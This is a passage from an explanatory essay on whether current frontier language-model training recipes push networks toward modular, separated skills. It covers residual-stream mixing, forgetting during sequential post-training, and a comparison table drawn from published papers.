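With g = 2 and u = −3, the output is about −5.3. Other activation functions are still in use. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) trained language models of up to 3.4 billion parameters with squared ReLU, whose output is never negative. In the theory, nonnegative outputs alone aren't enough to separate neurons.

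One recent change does limit cancelling signals, which Qian and colleagues identified as a weakness of mixed networks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has four parallel residual streams instead of one, and a matrix mixes them between layers. The matrix's entries can't be negative, and each row and column adds up to 1. Suppose two streams carry a and b, and such a matrix turns them into 0.75a + 0.25b and 0.25a + 0.75b. Recovering a would take 1.5 times the first minus 0.5 times the second, which the next matrix can't compute because it can't subtract.

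This design is meant to stabilize training. It leaves mixing within each stream unrestricted, and the layers can still subtract. It could preserve some separation between streams, but it doesn't reward the model for putting different functions in different streams.

Energy also influences model size. Active parameters use energy every time someone runs a model, so developers have a reason to train a model with fewer of them for longer. Apte calculates that the three open-weight models trained on about 480 to 700 tokens per active parameter, compared with roughly 20 under an older rule for using training computation efficiently in dense models. Active parameters are therefore scarce relative to the data. In Béna and Goodman's networks, a shortage of neurons made two groups divide the work. But in *Buchnera*, a similar pressure for economy led two pathways to share enzymes, so scarcity could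 also lead to more sharing.

### Does anything reward old skills?

Pretraining mixes tasks in every batch, which works like constant replay and largely prevents forgetting, but it doesn't prevent conflicts between tasks. Forgetting becomes a risk again when training moves to narrower data. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on one objective after another can gradually degrade earlier abilities.

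The GLM-5 developers therefore added a final distillation stage, which used the last checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers and mixed prompts from those stages. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes such a teacher as a memory of an earlier stage of training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a similar solution. Its developers trained on one domain after another in a carefully chosen order, which reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it. They then used the best checkpoint for each type of task as a teacher.

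The amount of forgetting varies a lot. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a model on logic, then mathematics, then code. The code stage lowered one logic score from 43.2 to 30.6, while mathematics scores hardly changed after the mathematics stage ended. Replay that trained the model towards its previous version raised the average score.

*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when large pretrained robot-control models learned tasks in sequence. Catastrophic forgetting returned when any one of three components was missing: a large pretrained model, reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, and an update method that changes only a small set of added parameters.

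Recent post-training thus does reward retention, often at the end. But restoring a lost skill doesn't favour networks that would have kept it, and distillation, like replay, doesn't require each skill to have its own weights. Repeated damage and repair might favour separating skills if training selected the models that needed the least repair. Choosing the best checkpoint for each type of task is a weak form of selection, but it rewards high scores on that task whether or not the skill is separate from others.

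### How much pressure could there be?

The case for some pressure relies on several weak effects adding up. Pretraining data recombine the same skills in a huge number of combinations, expert routing restricts which parts of the model can process a token, four-bit rounding produces errors of about the right size, and the last stages of training reward skills learned earlier. Frontier models also train for so long that even a slight preference for separation could have a large effect.

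However, these effects don't necessarily add together. The skills that recombine also overlap, and Saha and colleagues' networks did not separate overlapping tasks. Expert routing may separate tokens by form rather than function. Rounding is about the right size only for some numbers, and a long training run also gives the network more time to compensate for it. The whole argument extrapolates from networks with dozens or hundreds of neurons, and no published experiment has measured any of these effects on modularity in a frontier model.

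A sceptic can point out that frontier training lacks the most reliable pressures found in small networks. Adding a connection carries no penalty, the goal is almost constant, dropout has largely disappeared, and the usual activation functions allow negative activity. Weight decay and Muon do not favour one rotation over another in the simple cases that theory covers. Low-precision training is designed to imitate high-precision training, and large models have so many connections that separate functions barely have to compete for them.

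Frontier models may still have modules. Han and colleagues found partly separate sets of neurons for language and formal reasoning in six dense models. Either ordinary training on varied data is enough to produce some specialisation, or it includes a pressure that the small experiments did not identify. Closed laboratories may also use undisclosed penalties or architectures.

The table compares the published recipes with the conditions studied in small networks. Any effect on the modularity of large models is inferred from those networks.

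| Condition | In frontier training? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goals that keep switching between combinations of the same subgoals | Absent in pretraining, partial afterwards | Nearly constant mixture in *DeepSeek-V4*; seven changes of stage for the largest model in *K2-Horizon*, and three switches between mathematics and code for the smallest |
| Cost on connections | Absent | Weight decay of 0.1 in three large models, according to Apte, but no price on the number of connections |
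| Locality | Absent from the usual loss, partial in the architecture | Communication affects expert design in *DeepSeek-V4* and *LongCat-Flash Technical Report*; *TA-MoE* is an exception that put it in the loss |
| Sparse weights | Absent | No limit on non-zero weights in the published recipes discussed here |
| Sparse activity | Present in mixtures of experts | 6 of 384 routed experts per token in *DeepSeek-V4* |
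| Noise that grows with activity | Partial | Dropout in decline, according to *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*; four-bit rounding in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* resembles it for larger values |
| Penalty on hidden activity | Absent | The z-loss in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* applies to final scores; clamping in *DeepSeek-V4* only sets a limit |
| Non-negative activity | Partial | SwiGLU allows negative values; the smaller models in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* use squared ReLU |
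| Reward for keeping old skills | Partial | Distillation from earlier checkpoints in *GLM-5* and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* restores skills without requiring separate parts |
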